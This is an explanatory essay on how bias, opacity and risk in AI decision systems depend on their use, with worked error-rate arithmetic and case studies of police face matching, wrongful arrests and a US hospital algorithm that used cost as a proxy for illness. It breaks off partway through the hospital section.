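# Bias and opacity in AI systems, and why the risk depends on the use

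## What bias, opacity and risk mean

Banks, hospitals, courts, police forces, employers and welfare offices use artificial intelligence (AI) to help them make decisions about people. Usually, a program takes in data about a person and produces a score, a match or a piece of text, and an official or a second program acts on it. Critics often point to two faults, bias and opacity. A system is biased if the errors it makes about people, or the outcomes they get, differ systematically between groups in a way that the system's purpose does not justify. It is opaque if the people affected, the staff who use it or outside inspectors cannot learn how it produced an output.

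The harm from bias or opacity varies greatly with how the system is used. A spam filter may misfile messages in one dialect of English more often than in another, and hardly anyone could explain why it misfiled a particular message. Usually the result is that somebody reads an email a day late. The same faults in a program that advises a judge on bail can keep a defendant in jail for months.

### Model, system and use

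Suppose a bank has a program that uses an applicant's income, debts and repayment history to estimate the chance, as a number between 0 and 1, that the applicant will fail to repay a loan. That program is the model. The bank connects it to a credit register, picks a threshold above which a warning appears, and designs the screen on which a loan officer sees the warning. The AI system consists of the model, data feed, threshold, screen and office procedure. The use is what the bank does with the result. It could send everyone above the threshold a leaflet about free budgeting advice, or it could refuse them the loan. With the same model, an applicant wrongly scored as risky would lose a house if the bank refused the loan, but would only receive an unneeded leaflet if the bank offered advice.

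Laws and technical standards often don't distinguish clearly between an AI model and an AI system. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and policy documents and found the boundary ambiguous. For neural networks, the layered calculations behind most current AI, they propose that a model consists of its architecture and its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A system is the model plus further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. A Chinese court had to make this distinction in a case that Sun and colleagues describe. It convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with them rather than with the underlying model, because components they had built around the model had led it to produce the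 material.

### Risk as likelihood times severity

In the simplest formula, risk is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines it in nearly the same way, as the "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity. *Risk levels*, a guide to the Act from the German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists spam filters, product suggestions, customer service chatbots and computer games among the great majority of applications that present no particular risk.

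The multiplication is easy to take too literally. *Operationalizing 'Risk' as a Legal and Computational Concept* points out that the word "risk" suggests quantities, but the Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, which call for a qualitative judgement. There is no agreed way to weigh one wrongful night in a cell against ten thousand late emails. The formula is still useful for separating how often an error will happen from how bad it will be, and both depend on the use.

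Specific terms describe how often a system makes errors. Suppose the bank scores 100 applicants, 10 of whom would fail to repay, and the system flags 17 people.

| | Would not repay | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted trait whom the system flags, here 9 of 90, or 10 per cent. The false negative rate is the share of people with the trait whom the system misses, here 2 of 10, or 20 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the trait, here 8 of 17, or 47 per cent. So a system that wrongly flags only one good payer in ten is still wrong about more than half the people it flags. Overall accuracy hides this, because the system is right about 89 of the 100 applicants, though a program that flagged nobody would be right about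 90.

People disagree about which of these numbers matters most. The applicant fears a false positive, while the bank fears a false negative because that would lose it money. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the parallel case of predictive policing, where the police may want few false negatives while residents of the area want few false positives.

Two features of the use drive the counts. One is the base rate, the proportion of people in the group who have the trait. Write b for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate. Then

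precision = b(1 − FNR) / [b(1 − FNR) + (1 − b)FPR].

With b at 10 per cent, this gives the 47 per cent in the table. If the bank runs the same system on customers of whom only 1 in 100 would fail to repay, it correctly flags 8 out of every 1,000 and wrongly flags 99. Precision drops to about 7 per cent, although the error rates have not changed. Even a fairly good model produces mostly false alarms when it is used to search a large population for something rare.

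The other is the threshold, which the bank can choose. Suppose a stricter setting flags only 5 of the 10 people who would not repay and 2 of the 90 who would. The false positive rate falls to about 2 per cent and precision rises to 71 per cent, but the bank misses half the bad loans. The looser setting is fine for mailing leaflets, since a wasted leaflet costs pennies. For refusing loans, the bank has to weigh its own losses against those of the people it turns away, and it cannot settle that from facts about the model.

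### What makes an error worse

The severity of harm depends first on what the system helps decide. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) sort nine areas of application into three tiers in *HALF*, a method for testing the fairness of large language models (the text-producing models behind chatbots). Medicine, law, recruitment and mental health count as severe; education, recommendations and translation as moderate; and news summaries and general chatbots as mild. They weight the tiers 3, 2 and 1, and acknowledge that these weights are a judgement. They also concede that a translation model would move from moderate to severe if a hospital used it with patients.

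Risk also depends on who is affected and how many people are affected. *Article 7* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists criteria for adding uses to the Act's legal category of high risk, and the list is useful for other purposes too. The criteria include how widely the system is used, whether it could harm many people or disproportionately harm one group, whether people can realistically opt out, and whether their age, knowledge or economic circumstances put them in a weak position towards the organisation using it. A shopper can ignore a recommendation they dislike, but someone who lives on a benefit has no other welfare office to try. Scale also matters because a flawed model repeats its error at every bank branch that uses it, whereas a prejudiced loan officer harms applicants at only one.

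The same criteria cover how far the system acts on its own and whether a human can override it. How much protection the human adds depends largely on how they use the output. Suresh and Guttag warn that a model that performs well in isolation can still lead to harm when people interpret its results, through automation bias (deferring to a machine because it is a machine) or confirmation bias (accepting output that fits what one already believed). A loan officer who has three minutes per file and sees only the score adds little protection.

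Finally, the risk depends on whether anyone can find the error and undo it. The recipient of a misfiled email can find it in the junk folder. A bank that refuses a good payer (a false positive) never learns of its mistake, because it never made the loan that would have proved it. The bad loans it grants (false negatives) do show up in its accounts, so its records contain almost no evidence of the first kind of error but plenty of the second. Under the Act's criteria, adverse effects on health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible.

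All of these features can change. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025), a white paper critical of sorting AI into fixed risk classes, observes that a low-risk system can become a high-risk one without any technical change if the incentives around its deployment shift. This could happen to the bank's mailing list for budgeting advice. The list is already in a database and ranks customers by risk, so a new manager might use it to automate loan refusals that staff now make by hand.

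### Where bias enters

Suresh and Guttag think that blaming a system's bias on "biased data" is too vague to be useful, and they illustrate this with two imaginary colleagues. A medical researcher finds that a model for detecting heart attacks misses more of them in women. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and it improves. Her co-worker finds that a model for rating job candidates gives women lower ratings. He also adds more examples of women, but nothing changes, because the labels in his data are ratings from people who marked women down, and the new examples have the same bias.

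Their framework therefore follows a model from data collection to deployment and distinguishes the points where harm can arise. Five of these points matter most for systems that judge people.

- **Past discrimination in the data.** Word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers derived from large bodies of text, tie "nurse" to women and "engineer" to men, since the text does. Perfect sampling would not help.
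- **Under-represented groups.** About 45 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million images, come from the United States and about 2 per cent from India, and a model trained on it is worse at recognising a bridegroom in an Indian photograph.
- **A bad proxy.** A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. If a company counts recorded errors as a measure of poor work, and watches one factory more closely than the others, that factory's workers will look worse.
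- **One model for unlike groups.** An earlier version of the paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), gives the example of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. Its levels differ in complex ways by ethnicity and sex, so a single model of complications may suit no group well, even with equal numbers of each in the data.
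- **Use outside the intended setting.** A court may take a score designed to predict future crime and use it to help fix the length of a sentence.

The remaining two sources of bias are in how developers build and test a model. Shrinking a model to make it cheaper to run can reduce accuracy on rare cases first, because its limited capacity goes to the most frequent patterns. If a test set contains few members of a group, testing will not reveal that the model works poorly for them. The categories overlap, as Suresh and Guttag say, and one system can have several of them at once.

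Unlike other sources of bias, use outside the intended setting can cause problems even when nothing is wrong with the model, so a developer who tests only the model will not find them. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) calls this "use-case bias" and notes that even a technically accurate model can become biased or unsafe when people rely on it for decisions it was not designed to support.

The resulting harm also takes different forms. Suresh and Guttag borrow a distinction between allocative harm, where a system denies people a loan, a job or some other good, and representational harm, where it stereotypes or stigmatises a group. A search engine or a chatbot can cause representational harm without making decisions about people. Allocative harm is easier to measure and gets most of the attention.

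### Three kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* distinguishes three reasons why people cannot see how an AI system works. Virginia Tech's *Reading Group Summary* (2019) lists the kinds of task these systems perform: detecting spam and credit card fraud, scoring borrowers, and identifying news trends.

The most obvious source of opacity is secrecy. A company keeps its model as a trade secret, or a public body withholds one to protect itself or to stop people gaming the rules. Disclosure would solve this problem, but it wouldn't help people who lack the expertise to read code. Most loan applicants would learn nothing from a bank's code and would need someone qualified to read it for them. Complexity can make a model opaque even to experts. A large model combines so many parameters to produce one score that no person can follow the calculation, and the parameters do not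 correspond to the kinds of reasons a loan officer would give.

A model's complexity is perhaps less of a barrier to detecting bias than it sounds. An inspector can compare false positive rates between groups without examining how the model works, using only the system's outputs, the true outcomes and a record of who belongs to which group. The more common obstacle is that those records are secret or nobody kept them.

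Opacity adds to harm partly by hiding bias from the people who could fix it. In the earlier example, the bank's system wrongly flagged nine of the 90 good payers. If six of those nine belong to a minority that makes up only 20 of the 90, the false positive rate is 30 per cent for the minority and about 4 per cent for everyone else. A manager who sees only the overall figure of 10 per cent has no reason to look for the difference.

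Opacity also stops affected people from contesting a decision. If a credit register wrongly lists a namesake's debt under an applicant's name, she could correct the error with one letter, but only if she knew that the debt was why she was refused. This can happen without bias, because an opaque system can wrong one person through a false record while treating every group alike. Both effects matter more when the stakes are higher. An unexplained film recommendation, for example, leaves nobody worse off.

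### Is safety a property of the model?

If the same model can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another, it may not be enough to ask whether a model is safe without saying for what use. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that, with a few exceptions, a question about safety has no answer until one specifies a context. Its main example is phishing, in which deceptive emails lure people to a harmful web page. A phishing email can look exactly like an ordinary one that mentions a project deadline and asks the reader to open an attachment. The malicious content is in the attachment, which the model that writes the email never receives. A developer could therefore stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. The paper concludes that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, in this case in email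 scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

The developer of a general-purpose model therefore has no single context to examine. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) suggests a "what-if" analysis, which starts with broad scenarios such as law enforcement, breaks them into specific ones such as predictive policing or the evaluation of evidence, and examines how each would affect people's rights.

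The argument is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that it applies "less strongly" to bias. They also make an exception for outputs that are wrong however they are used, such as sexual images of children, and say that studying the model makes sense where people rely too heavily on a flawed model for legal or medical advice. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

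Tests of language models partly support both sides. Mekky and colleagues ran eight models through twelve sets of tests in their nine areas, scoring fairness from 0 to 1. Scores from different tests are hard to compare because the tests measure different things, but the models' rankings on each test are still informative. The small open model LLaMA 3B came last of the eight on clinical questions that varied the patient's sex and ethnicity (0.18) and first on the education test (0.87). Claude 4 came first on those clinical questions and second to last on legal cases. An employer or a hospital cannot infer from a good result in one field that a model will be fair in another.

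Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Contextual StereoSet*, kept the test questions fixed and changed only the setting. They asked models which of three descriptions, one of them a stereotype, "most people would consider typical". Placing the question in 1990 instead of 2030 significantly raised the choice of stereotypes in four of the six models given the fullest version of the test, by up to 9 percentage points. In one model, specifying an audience "unlike you" raised it by 13 points. They conclude that bias is "not a fixed property of a model". Their results also support a more cautious reading, that the setting shifted a tendency already present, since each of the six models chose the stereotype between 70 and 80 per cent of the time across all settings combined. The question is also odd, because a model that expects people in 1990 to have held more stereotypes may be right. The experiment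 does establish that a score from one setting is a poor guide to how a model will behave in another. *Breaking the Benchmark* (2025) also reports that small changes of context bring out stereotyped reasoning in models that look fair on standard tests.

Some defects stay with a model wherever it is used. If word embeddings associate nursing with women, every translation tool, chatbot and speech recogniser built on them carries that association, and changing the threshold or the screen in one product doesn't fix the others. Personal data raised a similar problem in 2023, when Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the data behind its model. OpenAI added disclosures and the service came back, but Sun and colleagues note that the data may already have been embedded in the model, where changes to the service could not remove it. Fixing the model itself is also difficult. According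 to *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), developers measure bias after training and then try to reduce it by trial and error, because they have no theory yet for working out which change in the training data would produce the model they want. An organisation that buys such a model inherits any defects the developers missed, and has to look for them in its own setting, with its own thresholds and on the people it serves.

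## Face matching on a phone, at a border and in a police database

Phones, passport gates and police forces all use face matching, in which a model compares two pictures of faces and scores how alike they are. A phone compares the person holding it with its owner. A British police search compares a suspect with about 19 million photographs of people whom police have detained. Many more strangers could match by accident in the police search, and a false match can make one of them a suspect.

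### From photograph to score

POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes face matching in three steps. The system finds the face in an image, turns its features into a numerical template, and compares that template with others to produce a similarity score. The template is a vector, an ordered list of often several hundred numbers. Developers train the model on many photographs of many people, adjusting it until pictures of the same person produce similar vectors and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The individual numbers do not correspond to simple features such as the width of a nose, so an officer cannot look at two templates and see why they matched.

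A common way to compare two vectors is to scale each to length 1, multiply the numbers in matching positions and add up the products. In an invented example with only two numbers per template, a passport photo gives (0.6, 0.8) and a camera image of the same person gives (0.8, 0.6), so the score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A stranger's face gives (1, 0), which scores 0.6 against the passport photo. With a threshold of 0.9, the system accepts the person in the passport photo and rejects the stranger.

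In practice, the scores for matching and non-matching pairs overlap. Blur, bad light or ten years of ageing can lower the score for two pictures of the same person, and strangers who look very alike can score high. In tests for *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a study by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, a pair of identical twins scored about as high against each other as two photographs of one person usually do. Wherever the threshold is set, the system will therefore accept some pairs of strangers or reject some genuine matches. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold.

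Suppliers also scale their scores differently, so 0.9 from one product is not equivalent to 0.9 from another. A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 per cent chance that the two pictures show the same person.

### One comparison or 19 million

Suppose the false match rate is one in a million. A stranger who picks up a phone and looks at it gets one comparison, and so has a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking it. If the phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner types a passcode. An automatic passport gate similarly compares a traveller's face with the photo stored in the passport, and anyone it rejects goes to an officer's desk.

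In a search, the system compares one picture with everyone in a database. If the database holds N photographs of other people and the false match rate is f, the expected number of false matches is

N × f.

With a false match rate (f) of one in a million and 19 million photographs (N), each search would return 19 false matches on average if nothing else limits the list. At least one false match is almost certain, with a probability of 1 − (1 − f)^N. To get only one false match in every ten searches, police would need a rate of one in 190 million. They could achieve that with a stricter threshold, but would then miss more of the people they are looking for. Capping the list at the best few candidates would shorten it without making anyone on it more likely to be guilty.

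Some border checks fall between these extremes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has studied systems that match air travellers against a gallery of expected passengers. For a flight with 300 passengers, the same false match rate gives one false match in about 3,300 searches. NIST distinguishes this kind of search, where the person should be in the database, from one where the person should not be, such as a casino's check for compulsive gamblers. The two uses can tolerate different rates of missed and false matches, because a missed match at a boarding gate causes a short delay, while a false match at a casino turns away a customer who is not in the database.

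A detective who searches a police database with a picture of a robber does not know whether the robber is in it. If the robber has never been in custody, every candidate the search returns is innocent of the robbery. EU law distinguishes between confirming an identity and searching for one.

### Cameras in the street

Live cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of people whom police or courts are looking for. According to POST, the system alerts nearby officers to a possible match and automatically deletes the images of people who do not match. The number of comparisons grows with the size of both the crowd and the watchlist.

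The base rate matters here, as it did for the bank's loan warnings. In an invented example, 100,000 people pass a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The system recognises 90 per cent of those 20 and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. Officers receive 18 correct alerts and about 10 false ones, so precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 64 per cent. If only two of the 100,000 were on the list, precision would fall to about 15 per cent. With 10,000 names on the watchlist, keeping wrongful flags to one in 10,000 people requires a false match rate of one in 100 million for each comparison.

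London's Metropolitan Police did much better. In 2024–25, according to POST, 2,067 of its 2,077 live alerts (99.5 per cent) were correct, and they led to 962 arrests. These figures do not include people on the watchlist who walked past without setting off an alert.

Police can make the same errors look larger or smaller by choosing what to divide them by. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) mentions a trial in Western Australia that scanned 1.38 million faces and produced 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts. That is less than a thousandth of one per cent of the faces scanned, but about one incorrect alert for every 14 arrests. The rate per face scanned gives a passer-by's risk of a wrongful stop, while an officer who has just received an alert needs to know what share of alerts are wrong. Civil Liberties Australia disputes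 how the police calculated their error rate.

Officers can usually check a live alert on the spot, which reduces the harm but doesn't eliminate it. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, is suing the Metropolitan Police after its cameras wrongly identified him. He says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. Shops have used the technology with fewer safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for serial shoplifters. Staff confronted customers over false matches, banned some of them and searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators later barred the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years, and noted more false positives in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

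### Testing the British police database

Most British police searches are retrospective, meaning that after a crime, officers start with an image from a security camera, phone or doorbell. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Trained operators check the possible matches the software returns, and an investigating officer then reviews any they confirm. The software is version 5.5 of a Cognitec product.

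The Home Office, the British interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test it and published the results in December 2025. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from acting and extras agencies, with some teenage police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, balanced to include about 30,000 each of Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The volunteer's photograph was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for another 3,914, in which anyone the software returned was a false match.

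With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But it also returns candidates when the right person is not in the database. The laboratory therefore measured two rates at different settings. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches that find a person who is in the database. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for a person who is not in the database that return at least one candidate above the threshold. The last five columns below give the false positive rate by the group of the person in the search picture.

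| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

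At 0.80 the rate was 0.4 per cent for Black men and 9.9 per cent for Black women, or 5.5 per cent for both together. About one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database therefore returned a candidate. This does not mean that one Black woman in ten will come under suspicion, or that one match in ten is wrong. The risk falls on the person the software wrongly returns, not the person in the search picture, though the two usually belong to the same group.

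The exact ratios between groups are imprecise. The 9.9 per cent comes from 60 Black women and has a standard error of 2.6 points, while the standard error for White volunteers is as large as the 0.04 per cent itself. The differences are still too large to be due to chance. They are also avoidable. An earlier test of a different algorithm, which the Metropolitan and South Wales forces use, found no demographic variation in retrospective searches with largely the same photographs, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023).

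Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes the false positives, but a different inequality between groups appears. The software then found 98 per cent of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91 per cent of the White ones and 87 per cent of the Black ones. A strict threshold protects innocent people in the database but harms some victims, because the software will miss their attackers more often.

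These rates are hard to predict for live use. The real database is about a hundred times larger than the test one. If every comparison had the same independent chance of a false match, a 2.7 per cent false positive rate on 180,000 photographs would become about 94 per cent on 19 million. The chance varies greatly between faces, so the true figure is probably lower, but it should still be well above 2.7 per cent. The volunteers' pictures were also generally good, unlike many security camera stills, and a real custody database does not contain equal numbers of each group.

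Police choices about whom to search for also affect who is falsely matched. The laboratory calculated who would be the top candid
in false matches at a threshold of 0.70. With equal numbers of searches for each group, 37 per cent of these people were Black women. When it weighted the searches to match arrests, the figure fell to 9 per cent. It concluded that the mix of people searched for can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does. But the algorithm still affects how false matches are distributed among groups. By the laboratory's arrest counts, Asian men made up about 7 per cent of the people searched for in the weighted calculation but 27 per cent of the false top candidates, while White men made up 69 per cent of the people searched for and 29 per cent of the false top candidates.

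### The fight over the threshold

The Home Office received draft findings of a possible problem in March 2024, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* draws on internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces. It reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the council ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced it. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 per cent to 14 per cent. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

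It isn't clear how much the police lost, because Wilding and Boffey don't report how many of the lost candidates were the right person. On the laboratory's photographs, even raising the setting from 0.80 to 0.90 loses only about seven true matches in every hundred, whereas three quarters of the police's lists disappeared. Perhaps most of those lists contained only innocent people, and the forces were complaining about losing bad leads. Or perhaps true matches from grainy footage score much lower than those from good photographs, and the stricter setting was discarding real suspects. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the tool becomes useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias.

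The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use, but the Home Office says that at the operational setting the software finds the right person, if present, in over 99 per cent of searches. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reach that level, and the differences between groups are large at those thresholds. The Home Office's statement that the bias arises in "a limited set of circumstances" therefore seems to understate it.

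Its main reply is that the software doesn't make the decisions. Trained staff must inspect every possible match and look for other evidence before anyone acts, and the police reissued their guidance to remind them of this. Cognitec instead told Biometric Update that later versions of the software had significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The police were still using version 5.5 when the current version was 5.9.

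Outsiders also cannot easily tell who is responsible for the threshold. A chief constable chooses it for all forces on the council's behalf, and the Home Office issues no guidance on it, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The data protection regulator learned of the bias only in the week before publication, which the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls disappointing. Anyone could have understood the problem from a one-page table, so it was opaque only because the people who had the table did not pass it on.

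The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from another supplier, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory evaluated it in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). In December 2025 the Home Office expected the algorithm to become operational in 2026. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, the Home Office says that forces will be able to roll it out from 2027 and calls it "without bias". The ministry had earlier claimed only that police *can* use the algorithm at settings with no significant variation between groups. Somebody will still have to choose the setting, as with the old software. The government also plans a law on police face recognition and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology.

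### What police gain, and how well they check

The police have a serious case for searching face databases. If a camera records a burglar whom nobody in the area recognises, the investigation may end unless police can search for the face. Wilding and Boffey report that Home Office tests in 2022 showed that an update to the database's search software had increased correct matches sevenfold. In 2025 the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches and to run one before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Police also use face matching to identify missing people and the dead.

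The Home Office cites a pilot of live cameras in Croydon, south London, that led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnap. Crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent compared with the previous year. The arrests are stronger evidence than the fall in crime, because the Home Office gives no comparison with similar places that had no cameras. In Home Office research from 2025, 64 per cent of people supported police use of the technology and 11 per cent opposed it.

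The case for retrospective searches rests on the assumption that false candidates do little harm because officers rule them out. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. But the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC, 2025), whose members oversee local forces, said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design". POST reports that the technology was then implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

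In November 2026 the inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know a match was intelligence rather than evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's account. Some acted without making enough further enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Users had also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. Forces made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 per cent of them, more than 215,000, returned at least one possible match for somebody to check, according to the inspectorate's figures in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026).

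Checking a match is also harder than it sounds, because the software has already picked out the faces most like the suspect's from millions of photographs. An officer who sees a strong resemblance between the two pictures has mostly confirmed that the software works. Evidence of another kind, such as where the person was that day, is far more useful.

### Robert Dillon's arrest

In August 2024 police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, for allegedly trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. A prosecutor later dropped the charges. Dillon sued the police in June 2026 with help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group. Much of what follows comes from the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), which presents Dillon's allegations rather than a court's findings.

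According to the ACLU, an employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran grainy surveillance pictures through a face recognition program, which returned Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant worker then picked his photograph out of a line-up, and the police used the match and the identification to get a warrant. The ACLU says they did not tell the court that a restaurant employee had described the suspect as a regular customer, that Dillon lived five hours away and said he had never been to the town, or that licence plate readers had not recorded his car near the restaurant.

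The program gave a similarity score of 93 percent, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. The score measured how similar the faces looked to the program, not the chance that Dillon was the man in the pictures. To estimate that chance, officers would also have needed to know how often strangers reach such a score with pictures that poor, how many people the system had searched, and whether the culprit was among them.

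Suppose, with invented numbers, that one stranger in a million scores 93 or more and that the database holds 10 million people. About ten innocent people would then reach that score. If the culprit is in the database and also reaches it, each of the 11 has about a 9 per cent chance of being the culprit. If the culprit is not in the database, that chance is zero, even though the scores are the same.

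The ACLU argues that the search had already spoiled the line-up as independent confirmation. A false match usually resembles the culprit, so the witness had to choose between a lookalike and a set of random faces. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a witness picks the real culprit 80 per cent of the time, and picks an innocent man who looks no more like him than the others in the line-up do 10 per cent of the time. If the witness picks someone who started with a one in 11 chance of guilt, that chance rises to 44 per cent. But if the innocent man is a lookalike whom witnesses pick 60 per cent of the time, it rises only to 12 per cent. The officers may still feel sure, because they have both a high score and a witness.

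Biometric Update, a trade publication, blames the police, because standard practice forbids an arrest on a match alone. The ACLU also blames the officers, but calls the technology unreliable too. A fairer algorithm might not have helped Dillon, who is white. The Florida system already runs algorithms from Idemia, the company that will supply the British police, though the versions may differ. Checking licence plate records and phoning his employer could have helped. Prosecutors cleared him after he sent text messages showing that he had worked a normal day when the crime took place. By then he had spent a night in jail, borrowed money and pledged his truck to pay for his release.

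The ACLU counts 15 people in the United States whom police are known to have wrongfully arrested after a false face match. The Federation of American Scientists reported at least nine as of March 2026. Police held one of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Most of the known victims are Black. Both counts are minimums, since a case becomes known only if someone discovers that a face search led to the arrest, and an error rate can't be calculated from them without the number of searches. The cases show that police have repeatedly arrested people based on a match that was supposed to be only a lead.

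### A one-to-one check that cost a driver his work

A one-to-one check offers few chances for a false match because it makes only one comparison, but it can also fail to recognise the right person. That error hardly matters when someone is unlocking a phone, but it matters more when their work depends on the check. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Britain, had to take photographs of his face to get into the Uber Eats app and work. In 2021 the company removed him from the platform after a failed check and told him that it had found continued mismatches in his pictures.

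Even a small error rate can cause frequent rejections when people are checked often. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the check wrongly rejects people in one group once in 1,000 attempts and people in another once in 100. A courier who takes two photographs a day for 250 days a year can expect one wrongful rejection every two years in the first group, and five a year in the second. If the company closes accounts after several failures, it will close a far larger share of accounts in the second group, even though the check is right at least 99 per cent of the time for both.

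Manjang took Uber to an employment tribunal with support from the Equality and Human Rights Commission and his union. The commission said nobody had told him his account was being closed or given him an effective way to challenge the technology. Uber denied that automated face matching was the reason he lost access, and said its checks included human review. He got his account back. In 2024 Uber paid him a settlement, so the tribunal never ruled on whether the check had discriminated against him.

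## A hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

American hospitals used a score to pick patients for extra care. The score predicted quite well how much a patient's care would cost, as its developer had trained it to do, but the hospitals wanted to know who was most ill. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that using predicted cost to choose patients put many Black patients behind healthier white ones.

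### Choosing patients for extra care

Many US health systems run programmes that give people with complex illnesses a dedicated team of nurses and extra primary care appointments, which should prevent some emergencies. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to rank patients by risk. Such tools scored about 200 million people in the United States each year, according to industry estimates at the time of the study.

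The hospital in the study used two thresholds. The software automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile. For those above the 55th percentile, doctors received background information and were asked to consider enrolling them. Everyone else continued with their ordinary care. They received no refusal that they could appeal, and many probably never knew they had a score.

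Developers usually keep such models secret, so outside researchers can document unequal results but can only guess at the cause. But Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a large academic hospital and obtained the scores, the insurance data that went into them, the quantity the model predicted, and health records showing how ill the patients turned out to be. Their main sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. All of them were insured, so lack of insurance cannot explain the results.

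At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At the same score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. The researchers estimated from earlier studies that the difference in diabetes severity corresponded to a 30 per cent difference in death rates.

The researchers then simulated a score without this gap. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

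Black patients made up about 12 per cent of the sample, and even the original score selected them at a higher rate than white patients. An inspector who compared only selection rates might have concluded that the score favoured Black patients. The bias became visible only when the researchers compared the scores with how ill patients were.

### How an accurate forecast misjudged need

The model used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The developer deliberately left out race.

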